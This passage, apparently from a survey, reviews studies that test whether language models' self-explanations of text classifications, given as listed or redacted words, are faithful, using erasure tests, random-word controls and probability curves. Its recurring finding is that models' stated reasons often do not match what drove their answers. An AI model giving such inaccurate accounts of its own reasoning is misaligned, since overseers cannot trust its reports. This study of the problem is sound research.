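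Each explanation can only pass or fail, so, as with a flip rate, a large loss of confidence that leaves the label unchanged does not count. The rule is stricter than a flip rate because a switch from "negative" to "positive" does not pass, since the model has still classified the review. A reply of "neutral" could mean that the model judges the review to be balanced or that it is declining to judge it. Madsen and colleagues agree with Jacovi and Goldberg that faithfulness is a matter of degree, but say they could not measure degrees for a single text when the model returns only words. They get a graded measure for each dataset from the share of explanations that pass.

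In the standard prompts, the researchers ask the model which words determine the sentiment, not which words determined its own answer. In the printed examples, the model's earlier label is also not in its context when it explains. The model could therefore be doing an ordinary annotation task, marking the words any reader would mark. The researchers also reworded the prompts to ask what "you" or "a human" would need, but this made little difference to the results for Llama 2 70B, the only model they tried it on. That would be expected if the model describes the text the same way regardless of who is supposed to be classifying it.

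### Five models and four tasks

The models are the chat versions of Llama 2 with 70 and 7 billion parameters, from Meta; Falcon with 40 and 7 billion, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi; and Mistral with 7 billion, from the French company Mistral AI. All five date from 2023, and anyone can download them. Madsen and colleagues left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI kept updating them, so nobody could have reproduced the results, and because its licence terms might have made the researchers liable for damage to the company.

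The researchers copied the settings of a public chat service run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, so that the replies would match what an ordinary user gets. They ran each prompt once. By default, Llama 2 and Mistral had no system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), but Falcon had one that included the statement that Falcon "will never decline to answer a question". A model passes the test by answering "unknown", so this instruction may have lowered Falcon's pass rates.

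| Dataset | Task | Test texts | Where the markers go |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Decide whether a film review is positive or negative | 25,000 | The review |
| bAbI-1 | Say where a person is in a very short artificial story | 1,000 | The story |
| MCTest | Answer a multiple-choice question about a story | 600 | The story |
| RTE | Decide whether a statement follows from a paragraph | 277 | The paragraph |

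The questions, answer options and statements stay complete, so on RTE the model can still read in the statement some of the details that the markers hide in the paragraph. RTE also has only 277 texts. Even if a model classified all of them correctly, a pass rate near one half would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point on IMDB.

Before scoring the explanations, the researchers discarded every refusal and every text the model had misclassified. They say they dropped the misclassified texts because a model that mistook a positive review for a negative one could seem to pass the counterfactual edit test without changing anything. Dropping these texts also helps with the listing and redaction tests, where a model that answered "unknown" to the full text would otherwise pass automatically.

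Excluding the texts a model misclassifies also has drawbacks. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted tests to cover wrong answers. The exclusion also means each model is tested on a different set of texts. A weak model's set consists of easy texts plus some lucky guesses, and an easy text may contain so much evidence that removing a short list of words could not make it unclassifiable. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusion makes comparisons harder and may leave an uneven mix of labels. This is a problem here because accuracy varied widely between models. Falcon 40B even classified slightly worse than Falcon 7B, which the researchers could not explain.

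### The Ned Kelly review

The appendix shows Llama 2 70B explaining its classification of a hostile review of a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly. The reviewer says the story is important to Australians "but this movie is awful", and complains that it seems to take place in America and that its Australian hero has an Irish accent. The reviewer ends by calling it "the worst film I have seen in a long time". The model correctly answers "negative".

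When prompted for a list, the model names "awful" and "worst". The script blacks out both words, but in a new session the model still answers "negative", so the explanation fails. When prompted to redact the review, the model blacks out "aKelly" (a typo in the original), "America" and "Irish", but leaves "awful" and "worst". It again answers "negative", so this explanation fails too.

The test scores both explanations as "not faithful", but for different reasons. The list contains the words most readers would choose. It fails because the rest of the review is still hostile. The complaints about the setting and the accent remain, and "but" after a remark on the story's importance suggests that criticism will follow. The model may have relied on those complaints, or it may have inferred the missing words, because "an important story … but this movie is" rarely continues with a compliment. Either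 way, "awful" and "worst" may have strongly influenced the original answer, since the failure shows only that the model could still classify the review as negative without them.

The redaction left "awful" and "worst" in the text, so "negative" is still the right answer, and the second classification doesn't show whether those two words mattered. The model either failed to identify the decisive words or did not follow the instruction. The first is less likely, because the same model named both words when the prompt asked for a list. It may have taken "redact" in its usual sense of hiding names and other identifying details.

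Rewording the prompt did not help. In three of the six versions of the redaction request, the model used seven markers instead of three, hiding more names and nationalities, but it never hid "awful" or "worst". Three words drawn at random from the 50-word review would include at least one of those two about 12 per cent of the time, and seven words would about 26 per cent of the time. On this review, the model's redactions were no better than a typical random draw.

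### Mary's office and Hotmail's storage

The appendix gives one example from each of two other datasets, using the same model. In the bAbI-1 story, Mary goes back to the office and John goes back to the bathroom, and the question is where Mary is. The RTE text is a news item about Microsoft increasing the storage limit of its e-mail service, Hotmail, and the statement to check against it is that Hotmail has raised its storage capacity to 250MB.

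| Text | Form | Words blacked out | Share of the text | Second answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ned Kelly review | List | awful, worst | 4% | Negative | Fail |
| | Redaction | aKelly, America, Irish | 6% | Negative | Fail |
| Mary's story | List | back (twice), office | 23% | Unknown | Pass |
| | Redaction | office, bathroom | 15% | Office | Fail |
| Hotmail news item | List | Microsoft, Hotmail, storage capacity, 250MB, Google, Yahoo, Lycos | 20% | Unknown | Pass |
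| | Redaction | Hotmail, 250MB, Google, Yahoo, Lycos | 12% | Unknown | Pass |

In Mary's story, both explanations hide "office", the one word that gives the answer, yet the list passes and the redaction fails. If anything, the redaction is the better choice of words, since "back" doesn't help locate Mary. The redaction fails because the model still answers "office" after the word is removed. The prompt names only two places, the hallway and the office, so a model that guesses between them will be right half the time. Llama 2 70B may also have leaned towards "office" whatever the story said. In the counterfactual part of the study, it still answered "office" under the standard prompt after an edit sent Mary to the hallway.

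After redacting the story, the model added that it would be difficult to tell where Mary is without the hidden words. The extraction step left that sentence in the text for the second classification, but the model still answered "office". It also answered "office" in the variants where no such sentence followed the story.

The Hotmail item passes the test in both forms, but both explanations include more words than necessary. A reader does not need the names of Google, Yahoo and Lycos, the rivals whose moves Microsoft was following, to check the statement about Hotmail. Hiding "250MB" should be enough to make the statement uncertain. The test does not penalize the extra names because it checks only whether classification has become impossible.

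Across the three redactions, Llama 2 70B also hid names, places, nationalities and an amount of storage, although it left "Microsoft" in the news item. If it tends to redact such words whatever the task, it will often pass when the answer depends on names and numbers and often fail when it depends on adjectives. Three examples are too few to establish this tendency. Redacting every name, place and number by script would be a simple way to check, and would show how many of the model's redactions pass without any insight into its own classifications.

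### Which models passed on which tasks

Madsen and colleagues chart the pass rates and describe the pattern in words, but don't give the percentages in the text. The README for their public code, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' page *Interpretability faithfulness and introspection in conversational LLMs*, explains how to rerun the experiments but contains no table of results.

Llama 2 70B's lists pass mainly on RTE and bAbI-1, where the 7-billion-parameter version does very poorly. On film reviews, Mistral 7B's lists far outperform those of every other model, including Llama 2 70B, which has ten times as many parameters. Llama 2 70B's redaction results are similar to its list results. Falcon 40B is the best at redacting film reviews, and on MCTest it does much better at redaction than at listing. But on bAbI-1 it redacts less successfully than Falcon 7B, which surprised the researchers because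 so few words in those stories matter.

Differences between the texts could explain much of Llama 2 70B's pattern. Madsen and colleagues point out that a person sees only two relevant words in a bAbI-1 story, the individual and the location. Hiding one place name can remove all the evidence. Film reviewers tend to repeat their opinions, so the low pass rate on reviews is weak evidence that Llama 2 70B chose the wrong words.

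Repetition cannot explain why Mistral's lists passed the test on the same kind of reviews. Mistral may have listed better words, listed more words, or been more likely to answer "unknown" when a review contained markers. The same possibilities apply to Falcon 40B's redactions. The study's best results could come from better explanations or from a greater tendency to answer "unknown", and there are no pass rates for random words to show which.

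The labels cause another problem on RTE. If the paragraph no longer mentions 250MB, the statement about 250MB no longer follows from it, so "no" and "unknown" are both reasonable answers. A model that reads the task strictly would answer "no" and fail the test, even though it had removed exactly the right words. For statements that did not follow from the full paragraph, "no" usually remains correct whatever the markers hide. Llama 2 70B's good results on RTE therefore depend on its answering "unknown" when "no" would also be defensible.

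### What a pass requires

The prompts call for words that are both the most important and indispensable, but the test checks only whether they are indispensable. A word can be the biggest influence on an answer without being indispensable, as "awful" may have been in the Ned Kelly review. The model's list was still wrong under the prompt's literal wording, because removing those words was supposed to make the sentiment impossible to determine. But people who ask a chat model why it chose a label usually want the main reasons, not a set of words whose removal would leave no basis for an answer. A low pass rate is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary explanations than about whether models can meet this stricter request.

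Longer explanations are also more likely to pass under the stricter request. If a review has ten hostile remarks, redacting the listed words makes the sentiment unclear only if the list covers most of those remarks, and the prompts set no limit on length. In the appendix, the two lists that pass cover about a fifth of their texts, and the list that fails covers 4 per cent. Three lists are too few to show a trend, but they show why a comparison between models needs to include the share of words each one removed.

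The published computing times roughly indicate how long the explanations were. On IMDB, Mistral took about 111 hours for listing and 39 for redaction, and Llama 2 70B took 275 and 78, although a redacted copy should be about as long as the review. A model takes longer when it writes more, so many replies to the listing prompt were probably much longer than a short list such as "awful" and "worst". The times also depend on the servers and on how often a model refused, and the extra text may have been commentary instead of listed words. Llama 2 70B showed the same pattern as Mistral but did not match its pass rate, so long replies alone do not explain Mistral's success.

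The markers could also lead a cautious model to answer "unknown" regardless of which words they cover. In one version of the Hotmail test, Llama 2 70B justified that answer partly by citing "several blank spaces in the paragraph where important information might have been included". That remark is also a self-explanation, so it does not prove that the blanks influenced the answer.

The Ned Kelly redactions are some evidence against this worry, because seven markers covered words with little bearing on the sentiment and the model kept its answer. The model had missed the important words, so its redactions were close to a random-word control. But this is only one review and one model, and it doesn't show how Mistral and Falcon respond to markers.

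A proper control would have been easy to run. The script that blacks out the listed words could have blacked out the same number of random words instead, which would have required one more classification per text.

Random words would pass fairly often on short texts even if the markers had no effect. Three words drawn from the 13 in Mary's story include "office" 23 per cent of the time. Eight drawn from the 41 in the Hotmail item include "Hotmail" or "250MB" 36 per cent of the time, and losing either could be enough for the model to answer "unknown". Llama 2 70B's high pass rates on bAbI-1 and RTE need to be compared with baselines of that size. On a long review, a few random words would rarely remove all the evidence, so a control could most strengthen the result for Mistral's lists on IMDB.

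In his November 2024 doctoral thesis, *New Faithfulness-Centric Interpretability Paradigms for Natural Language Processing*, Madsen warns that an explanation listing important words "might not be better than simply pointing at random words". The study of self-explanations, on which he is first author, lacks this comparison with random words.

### Replies on masking and on negative results

Madsen and colleagues replace words with a marker because deleting them can leave ungrammatical text of a kind that was rare in the model's training data. They also tested the warning about redacted words on complete texts, and Llama 2 70B was about as accurate with it as without it. This shows that the wording of the prompt is safe, but it does not test how the model handles text that contains markers. In the thesis, Madsen is more cautious about erasure in general. He writes that the method "cannot be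 applied to just any model" because removing words produces unfamiliar inputs, and he proposes training models on texts with randomly hidden words so that they can handle gaps.

The researchers caution that an explanation that failed might have passed with different wording. This matters less for Llama 2 70B, whose pass rates hardly changed across the wordings they tried. They consider the difficulty of getting faithful explanations serious enough to be a safety concern. They did not try to improve the results by putting worked examples in the prompt, because writing a correct example would require knowing the true explanation of a model's answer, which nobody does.

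They also admit that the test depends on the model understanding the prompt. They argue that the prompts use natural wording, and that high accuracy or a high pass rate on at least one dataset suggests the model understood them. The Ned Kelly redaction is a problem for this argument. A model that takes "redact" to mean hiding names and figures would do well on the Hotmail item and badly on the review, so success on RTE would not show that it understood the same word in a request about sentiment.

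*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) later used the same check for listed words and for redactions made by the model. *Mind the Gap* tested other models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks, and found that their self-explanations largely agreed with human judgment but did not fully follow the models' decision process. Similarly, a person would probably have picked the same two words that Llama 2 70B listed for the Ned Kelly review, but the model reached the same answer without them.

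## Named words against gradients, human highlights and random words at equal length

Madsen and colleagues did not run a random-word control, but Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) did in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*. They masked the words a model named and counted how often its label changed, then did the same with words picked by attribution methods, by human annotators and at random. After they trained three open models on the tasks, masking the named words changed more labels than masking random words. Masking the human highlights changed even more, although the annotators had never seen the models.

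The study covers Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo on three datasets. Sentence pairs in e-SNLI are labeled entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. Fact-checking claims in FEVER are labeled "supports" or "refutes". MedicalBios has about 100 short biographies, which the model classifies as describing a psychologist, surgeon, nurse, dentist or physician. The main flip-rate tables cover only e-SNLI and MedicalBios and leave out GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers compared the words GPT-4 Turbo named with human highlights but report no erasure results for it.

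### Fixing the number of words

One e-SNLI pair reads "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" and "There are ten children playing". Annotators highlighted "Five" and "ten" as the evidence for a contradiction. In the study's "Top-Var" prompt, the model receives the text and a label and has to list the k most important words, where k is the number of words the annotators highlighted in that text (2 in this example). In the erasure test, the label in the prompt is the model's own prediction, even when that prediction is wrong.

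The researchers also used an "Unbound" prompt, which set no limit on the number of words. Erasing the words that the trained Llama 3 listed under this prompt flipped 64 or 72 per cent of its e-SNLI labels, depending on the prompt's wording. With Top-Var, the figures were 47 and 51 per cent. Erasing the human highlights flipped 62 per cent, so the Unbound results alone would have suggested that the model identified the words behind its labels better than the annotators did, when its lists were probably just longer.

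The lengths are not exactly equal, however. Chat models often return the wrong number of words, or words that are not in the text. The researchers cut long lists down to k words but could not lengthen short ones, so a list of named words may contain fewer than k words, while the other methods can always supply k. This puts named words at a disadvantage in every comparison below, including the one with random words.

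The prompt asks which words are "most relevant to understanding the relationship between the premise and the hypothesis". As with Madsen's prompts, the model could treat the request as an ordinary annotation task.

### Models that gave almost every text the same label

The first round of tests used the models as released. The table shows the percentage of labels that changed. Each cell for named words has two figures, one for a normal wording of the request and one for a short wording.

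| Task | Model | Named words | Human highlights | Random words | Every word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Mistral | 1.7 / 2.3 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| | Llama 2 | 1.7 / 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| | Llama 3 | 24.0 / 22.7 | 31.7 | 24.7 | 69.7 |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.3 / 44.3 | 55.7 | 41.3 | 89.0 |
| MedicalBios | Mistral | 28.4 / 30.7 | 60.2 | 9.1 | 97.7 |
| | Llama 2 | 33.6 / 26.4 | 38.2 | 10.9 | 60.0 |
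| | Llama 3 | 45.4 / 46.3 | 43.1 | 14.7 | 70.6 |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.5 / 20.9 | 36.4 | 5.5 | 74.5 |

On e-SNLI, Mistral and Llama 2 hardly ever changed their answers, even when the researchers masked both sentences completely, because of label collapse, in which a model gives nearly every input the same label. Suppose a model answers "entailment" for 97 of 100 pairs and also when the sentences are blank. Masking everything then changes only three answers. The flip rate would be low whether the list of words was perfect or useless, so it can't be used to judge the list.

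Fayyaz and colleagues found that the open models were close to random accuracy on e-SNLI and FEVER, and that their predictions were heavily skewed towards one label. For one of Llama 2's wrong "entailment" answers, a gradient method put most of the weight on the word "entailment" in the instructions and very little on the two sentences. When they masked the instructions as well, flip rates rose to as much as 100 per cent. They take this to mean that the model relied on the instructions regardless of the sentences. But without instructions the model has no classification task, so its answer would probably change anyway. The near-zero flip rate with the sentences masked is better evidence of collapse onto one label.

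Madsen's team dropped misclassified texts before scoring, which would not solve this problem. A model that always answers "entailment" would keep all the pairs where that is the correct answer, and it would still answer "entailment" after any erasure. Fayyaz's team kept every text and suggests that low accuracy may be why earlier studies were inconclusive.

In a milder form of collapse, a model defaults to one label only when all the text is masked. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* tested three models on sorting food recall notices by type of hazard. Gemma 2B labelled every fully masked notice "biological". It had already given that label to 30 per cent of the complete notices, so erasure could change at most 70 per cent of its answers. Gemma 7B labelled 92 per cent of the fully masked notices "foreign bodies", a much rarer category, so erasure could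 change far more of its answers. Llama 3 8B mostly replied that the text was missing.

Flip rates from different models therefore have different ranges. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) reports the same problem for comprehensiveness and sufficiency on film reviews, where the highest and lowest possible scores differ notably between models. It recommends normalising the scores before comparing them. For flip rates, the "every word" column is a rough guide to the range, but rates can exceed it because erasing a few words can change a model's label when erasing all of them would not.

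### Training the models first

To fix this, the researchers fine-tuned the three open models on each task, using labelled examples without explanations. They had 5,000 training examples for each of e-SNLI and FEVER. They used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Accuracy rose sharply on both datasets and slightly on MedicalBios, where the models had already done well.

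Masking every word now changed 63 to 77 per cent of the e-SNLI labels. This is about what one would expect from a working classifier, since two thirds of its answers would change if it used the three labels equally often and gave every blank text the same one.

The next table gives the flip rates after five passes through the training data, with at most k words masked. Saliency ranks words by the gradient of the predicted label. Input-times-gradient also multiplies the gradient by the numbers that represent the word.

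| Words masked | e-SNLI: Mistral | e-SNLI: Llama 2 | e-SNLI: Llama 3 | Bios: Mistral | Bios: Llama 2 | Bios: Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named, normal prompt | 37.0 | 50.3 | 47.0 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 16.1 |
| Named, short prompt | 40.3 | 55.0 | 50.7 | 19.5 | 17.7 | 16.1 |
| Attention | 48.0 | 61.0 | 48.7 | 20.4 | 11.5 | 5.4 |
| Saliency | 52.7 | 54.7 | 55.0 | 14.2 | 17.7 | 14.3 |
| Input-times-gradient | 45.3 | 53.3 | 56.0 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 15.2 |
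| Human highlights | 49.7 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 21.2 | 24.8 | 24.1 |
| Random | 32.7 | 45.0 | 36.7 | 9.7 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| Every word | 66.3 | 63.0 | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.2 | 74.1 |

Fayyaz's team conclude that attribution methods generally outperform prompting because they draw on the model's internal workings. The e-SNLI results for Mistral and Llama 3 support this, with both gradient methods beating both prompts by 4 to 16 percentage points. For Llama 2, the short prompt matches the gradient methods. On the biographies, no method clearly wins. Llama 3's named words do slightly better than either gradient method, and most of the gaps amount to a few texts.

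Fine-tuning may also have made the named words worse. On e-SNLI, the overlap between Llama 3's named words and the human highlights fell from 43 to 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, where random words score 27. Over ten passes through the training data, the overlap fell as accuracy rose, with a correlation of -0.90. The saliency method's overlap rose from 41 to 45. A model trained to reply with a single label may lose some of its ability to carry out other requests, such as listing words. If so, part of the gap between gradients and named words is a side effect of fine-tuning, and an ordinary chat model that is accurate without extra training might give better explanations.

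The human highlights beat the named words in all six columns. They also beat all three attribution methods in four columns; the exceptions were saliency for Mistral and attention for Llama 2 on e-SNLI. The comparison slightly favours the annotators, because k is set to the number of words they highlighted and so their lists always reach it, but the result still counts against the idea that a model has special access to the reasons for its answers. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* also found human highlights among the most faithful explanations in its food recall test, and concludes that self-explanations do well because they imitate human judgment. Llama 3's e-SNLI results only partly fit that conclusion. Its named words overlapped with the highlights barely more than random words would, but erasing them still flipped clearly more labels than erasing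 random words did.

### Why the biographies became harder to flip

On MedicalBios, fine-tuning lowered the flip rates. Masking the human highlights changed 60 per cent of Mistral's labels before fine-tuning and 21 per cent after. For Llama 3 the rate fell from 43 to 24 per cent, and for Llama 2 from 38 to 25 per cent. The rates for named words fell too.

Masking every word still changed 74 to 84 per cent of the labels, so the trained models clearly used the biographies and label collapse cannot be the cause. The most likely explanation is that the models had learned to classify from fewer words. One biography mentions "surgical training", the MRCS (the British surgeons' examination), a junior hospital post and two hospitals. When "surgical" is masked, a model that has seen many such biographies can still infer a surgeon from the examination or the post, whereas a model that depends on that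 word cannot. The two e-SNLI sentences about the children offer no such alternative, because nothing else in them repeats the numbers.

A drop in flip rate can therefore mean that the classifier has improved while the quality of the explanations has stayed the same. The before-and-after comparison for Mistral is also imperfect because the two tests did not cover the same set of texts. The percentages in the first table correspond to whole numbers out of 88 biographies, and those in the second to whole numbers out of 113. Perhaps the researchers could not use some of the untrained model's replies.

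### The paper's two random baselines

The paper compares named words with random words in two ways that are easy to confuse because each appears as a row marked "Random".

One random-word baseline is in the table of agreement with human annotators. The table measures overlap with the annotators' highlights using the F1 score, which combines the share of chosen words that annotators also highlighted with the share of highlighted words that the method found. Random words score 26.5 on e-SNLI, 33.9 on FEVER and 22.0 on MedicalBios, averaged over 100 draws. On FEVER, the words that Mistral, Llama 2 and Llama 3 named all scored below the random level, both before and after fine-tuning. This low overlap does not show that removing the named words had less effect on the answer than removing random words, and the main tables have no FEVER flip rates to test that.

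These overlap scores also show roughly how much text the erasure tests removed. If annotators highlight k of a text's n words, a random draw of k words matches, on average, a share k/n of the highlights. A random score of 26.5 therefore implies that annotators highlighted about a quarter of the words in an e-SNLI pair. Randomly masking a quarter of the words in two short sentences does a lot of damage, which explains why it flipped 33 to 45 per cent of the trained models' labels. On the biographies, randomly masking about a fifth of the words flipped only 6 to 10 per cent of the labels.

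Those last figures come from the other random row, in the flip-rate tables. That row is the relevant one for judging whether the named words mattered to the model.

### How named words compare with random ones

After fine-tuning, masking the named words flipped more labels than masking random words for all three models, on both tasks and with both prompts. On e-SNLI the difference was 4 to 8 percentage points for Mistral, 5 to 10 for Llama 2 and 10 to 14 for Llama 3. On the biographies it was 5 to 10 points for Mistral and 9 to 10 for the other two. Random masking changed few labels on the biographies, so masking the named words flipped roughly one and a half to two and a half times as many.

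These gaps are modest and the samples fairly small. Treating the two flip rates as independent gives each difference a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points. Mistral's 4-point advantage on e-SNLI could easily be chance, while Llama 3's advantage with the short prompt on the same task almost certainly was not. For Llama 3 on the biographies, 18 labels changed against 7, out of 112. Comparing the flips text by text would be more precise, but it requires the individual results.

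The random row is uncertain because it appears to rest on a single random draw per text. Every figure in it corresponds to a whole number of texts, which an average over many draws would almost never produce. One lucky or unlucky draw could shift the figures by several points. The 100 draws behind the overlap scores required only arithmetic, whereas each extra draw in an erasure test requires running the model again on every text. With 300 sentence pairs and models of this size, ten draws would still have been feasible.

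Human highlights show how much better a list could do. On e-SNLI, human highlights beat random words by 15 to 25 points, and the named words gained between a quarter and two thirds of that advantage. On the biographies, the named words gained about half of it in most cases.

The results for the untrained models are less consistent. For Llama 3 on e-SNLI, the named words flipped 24 and 23 per cent of the labels and random words flipped 25 per cent. Masking everything changed 70 per cent, so this was not a case of collapse. GPT-3.5 Turbo's named words also flipped about as many labels as random words on that task, at 41 and 44 per cent against 41. On the biographies, the named words flipped two to five times as many labels as random words for all four models. These lists had a length limit that the paper calls "Top-Ratio", but the table does not give the length of the random draws, so the match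 in length is less certain than in the second table.

The difference between the tasks is plausible. "Surgical" points to a surgeon by itself, and almost anyone would name it. In e-SNLI, the answer depends on how a word in one sentence relates to a word in the other, and a list of important words expresses a relation poorly. For the pair about the soccer game, Llama 3 named "children" and "playing", which appear in both sentences, so removing them leaves "Five" and "ten" in place.

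All the open models in the study had 8 billion parameters or fewer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that the share of self-explanations that change the model's answer rises by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The models in that paper rewrote the text to get a different label, so they could add words as well as remove them. The result suggests that larger models are better at identifying what would change their answers, but it does not show that the words they name would outperform random ones.

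### Few other studies have run this control

Fayyaz's flip-rate tables appear to be the only published results from 2024 to 2026 that compare the words a model names with random words in text classification. Several other studies make nearly the same comparison.

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, tested four open models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, on film reviews and on news articles about forced labour. The random baseline they describe masks the model's named words in random order. It measures how much the order of removal matters, but doesn't test whether masking other words would have had as much effect.

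The food recall study has something closer to a random control, although it does not call it one. The researchers masked each notice in steps of 20 per cent, first from the most important words to the least, then in reverse. They gave every word the model had not named the same minimal score and broke ties at random, so the first step of the reverse run hid a random fifth of the words, almost entirely ones the model had not named. Masking the most important words first changed labels early for all three models. In the reverse run, only Llama 3 tended to keep its answer, so losing supposedly unimportant words also disrupted the two Gemma models. The researchers present these results as curves, and the fixed steps do not match the number of words the model named in each notice.

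*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) used a separate reference classifier, not the language model itself, to pick the words that supported each label in a collection of news stories. The language model's accuracy was 84.8 per cent without those words and 85.4 per cent without random ones, and about 7 per cent of individual predictions differed between the two conditions. The accuracy gap is only 0.6 points, but accuracy doesn't capture all of these differences, because changes from wrong to right cancel out changes from right to wrong.

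In *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (2026), a language model cited three features as the best explanation of which products a shopper would buy again. The researchers masked either those three or three random ones, then measured the effect on separate recommendation models rather than on the language model. The cited features showed a "less consistent pattern" than features chosen by attribution methods. The experiment tests whether the language model understood shoppers, not whether it understood its own decisions.

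Herrewijnen and colleagues consider the method used in Fayyaz's study, among others, unsuitable for self-explanations, partly because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Fayyaz's team switched off random sampling, so this should have had little effect on their results. Where run-to-run variation does matter, a random-word control helps, because the variation would change labels at a similar rate whether the named words or random words were erased.

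### What a good control matches

A strict control matches the named words in number, kind and position, so that any advantage the named words show over it can only come from the particular words the model chose.

The random control should match the number of words actually masked in each text, not the number requested. If a model is asked for five words but only three of those it returns occur in the text, the random draw should have three. Repeated words can also change the count. "Children" occurs in both sentences of the soccer pair, so a script that masks every match removes two words for one entry in the list.

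Brandl and Eberle found that stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") make up 43 per cent of the film-review text and 38 per cent of the forced-labour articles. Choosing random control words of the same parts of speech (nouns for nouns, adjectives for adjectives) removes the advantage that a model gets just by avoiding stop words. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) used a related precaution when testing words chosen by attribution methods. The study replaced the chosen words and, separately, an equal number of random words with others of the same part of speech, which kept the grammar largely intact. Replacing the chosen words harmed the model's next-word predictions far more.

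Removing a stop word can also change a model's prediction. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, deleted single words from models' written reasoning and looked for deletions that changed the next predicted word. In one example, deleting "and" changed it. When asked whether such deletions would make a difference, the same models wrongly answered no for 11 to 80 per cent of the words whose deletion did, depending on the model and the dataset. A model that fails to recognise influential stop words would leave them off its list, while a random draw would sometimes include them. This would narrow the gap between named and random words. A control matched by part of speech would hide this effect, so it is worth reporting both controls.

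Named words may cluster in one sentence or form a phrase, and erasing three consecutive words damages a text differently from erasing three scattered ones. *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (2023) addressed this for explanations that link a phrase in one part of the input to a phrase in the other. Its random baseline drew a phrase from each part, with the number and length of phrases sampled from the same distributions as the human annotations.

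The soccer pair shows how much the method of drawing random words matters. It has 13 words, and removing either "Five" or "ten" ends the contradiction. Two words drawn at random include at least one of them 29 per cent of the time. Excluding "after", "a", "There" and "are" from the draw raises the chance to 42 per cent, and also taking one word from each sentence raises it to 44 per cent. Llama 3's list contained neither number. Fayyaz's control was the easiest of these three to beat, and no published study has yet compared a model's named words with the two harder ones.

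## Masking named words one at a time and tracking the probability

Masking a word can cut the model's confidence from 99 to 55 per cent without changing the label, so a flip rate counts that word the same as one that has no effect. With an open model, a tester can measure the loss directly. Brandl and Eberle masked words one after another and tracked the probability of the model's answer, using words named by four models, words highlighted by humans and words picked by attribution methods. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Korbinian Randl and colleagues also masked words in stages but recorded only the label. In both studies, the named words resembled human highlights more than the attribution methods' words did, and they did about as well in the erasure tests. But the resemblance is weak evidence that the models reported the words they had used.

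### Reading the probability of an answer

Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the model is told to reply with a one-word label, the tester can read the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" at the point where the reply begins. These probabilities shift at least slightly with almost any change to the input. The confidence a model states in its reply is generated text, and ChatGPT often wrote the same round number before and after a deletion.

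Brandl and Eberle track the difference between two of these probabilities:

gap = p(correct answer) − p(alternative answer)

The gap is close to 1 when the model gives the correct answer a much higher probability than the alternative, zero when it gives them equal probability, and negative when it gives the alternative a higher probability.

The gap can also shrink because both labels become less probable. Suppose masking lowers "positive" from 0.90 to 0.30 and "negative" from 0.05 to 0.02, and the lost probability moves to replies such as "unclear". The gap falls from 0.85 to 0.28, but "positive" is still 15 times as probable as "negative", compared with 18 times before. To compare only the two labels, a tester can divide each probability by their sum, which gives "positive" 95 per cent before masking and 94 per cent after.

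Large changes in the scores can also have little effect on a probability close to 1. If "positive" and "negative" are the only likely answers and their scores differ by 8, the gap between their probabilities is 0.999. Halving the score difference to 4 lowers the gap only to 0.964. A curve that stays flat for the first few masked words may therefore mean that the model had more evidence than it needed, even if each word contributed substantially to the scores.

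Some closed services also return the probabilities of likely tokens, so a tester doesn't always need an open model to draw a curve.

### Two curves with the same flip

In this invented example, a model labels a review positive, and two explanations each name four words. The tester masks the words in order and records the gap.

| Words masked | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
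| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 4 | -0.10 | -0.10 |

The label flips at the fourth word in both columns, so a flip test gives the two explanations the same result. The gap has also fallen by 1.00 in both by then. But masking the first word of the first explanation removed more than half of the gap, while masking the first three words of the second removed little of it. The average fall over the four steps is 0.76 for the first explanation and 0.31 for the second.

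The columns could come from the same four words masked in two different orders. Once the tester has masked all four, the remaining text is identical, so both columns end at the same probability. That final probability depends only on which words the explanation contains, while the earlier ones also depend on their order. This matters because many explanations have no order. Human annotators mark words without ranking them, and a chat model may return a plain list.

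### Greedy ordering

Brandl and Eberle use a greedy ordering to draw a curve for an unranked set. In its basic form, a greedy search masks each word separately and keeps the mask that lowers the gap most. It then tries each remaining word together with those already masked, and repeats this until no words remain. Four words take 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 trials, and twenty words take 210.

An attribution method usually ranks the words once, from the full text, and the tester masks them in that order even if a different order would lower the gap faster. The greedy search instead runs the model at every step and chooses the next word using the same quantity that the test scores. It therefore gives an unranked set a nearly ideal order, while errors in an attribution method's ranking stay uncorrected.

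An invented example shows the size of the advantage. Suppose the model's four words lower the gap by 0.50, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and that these effects add up. Also suppose an attribution method finds four words with a larger combined effect, 1.00, but ranks them badly.

| Words | Order | Fall after 1, 2, 3 and 4 words | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model | Greedy | 0.50, 0.75, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.75 |
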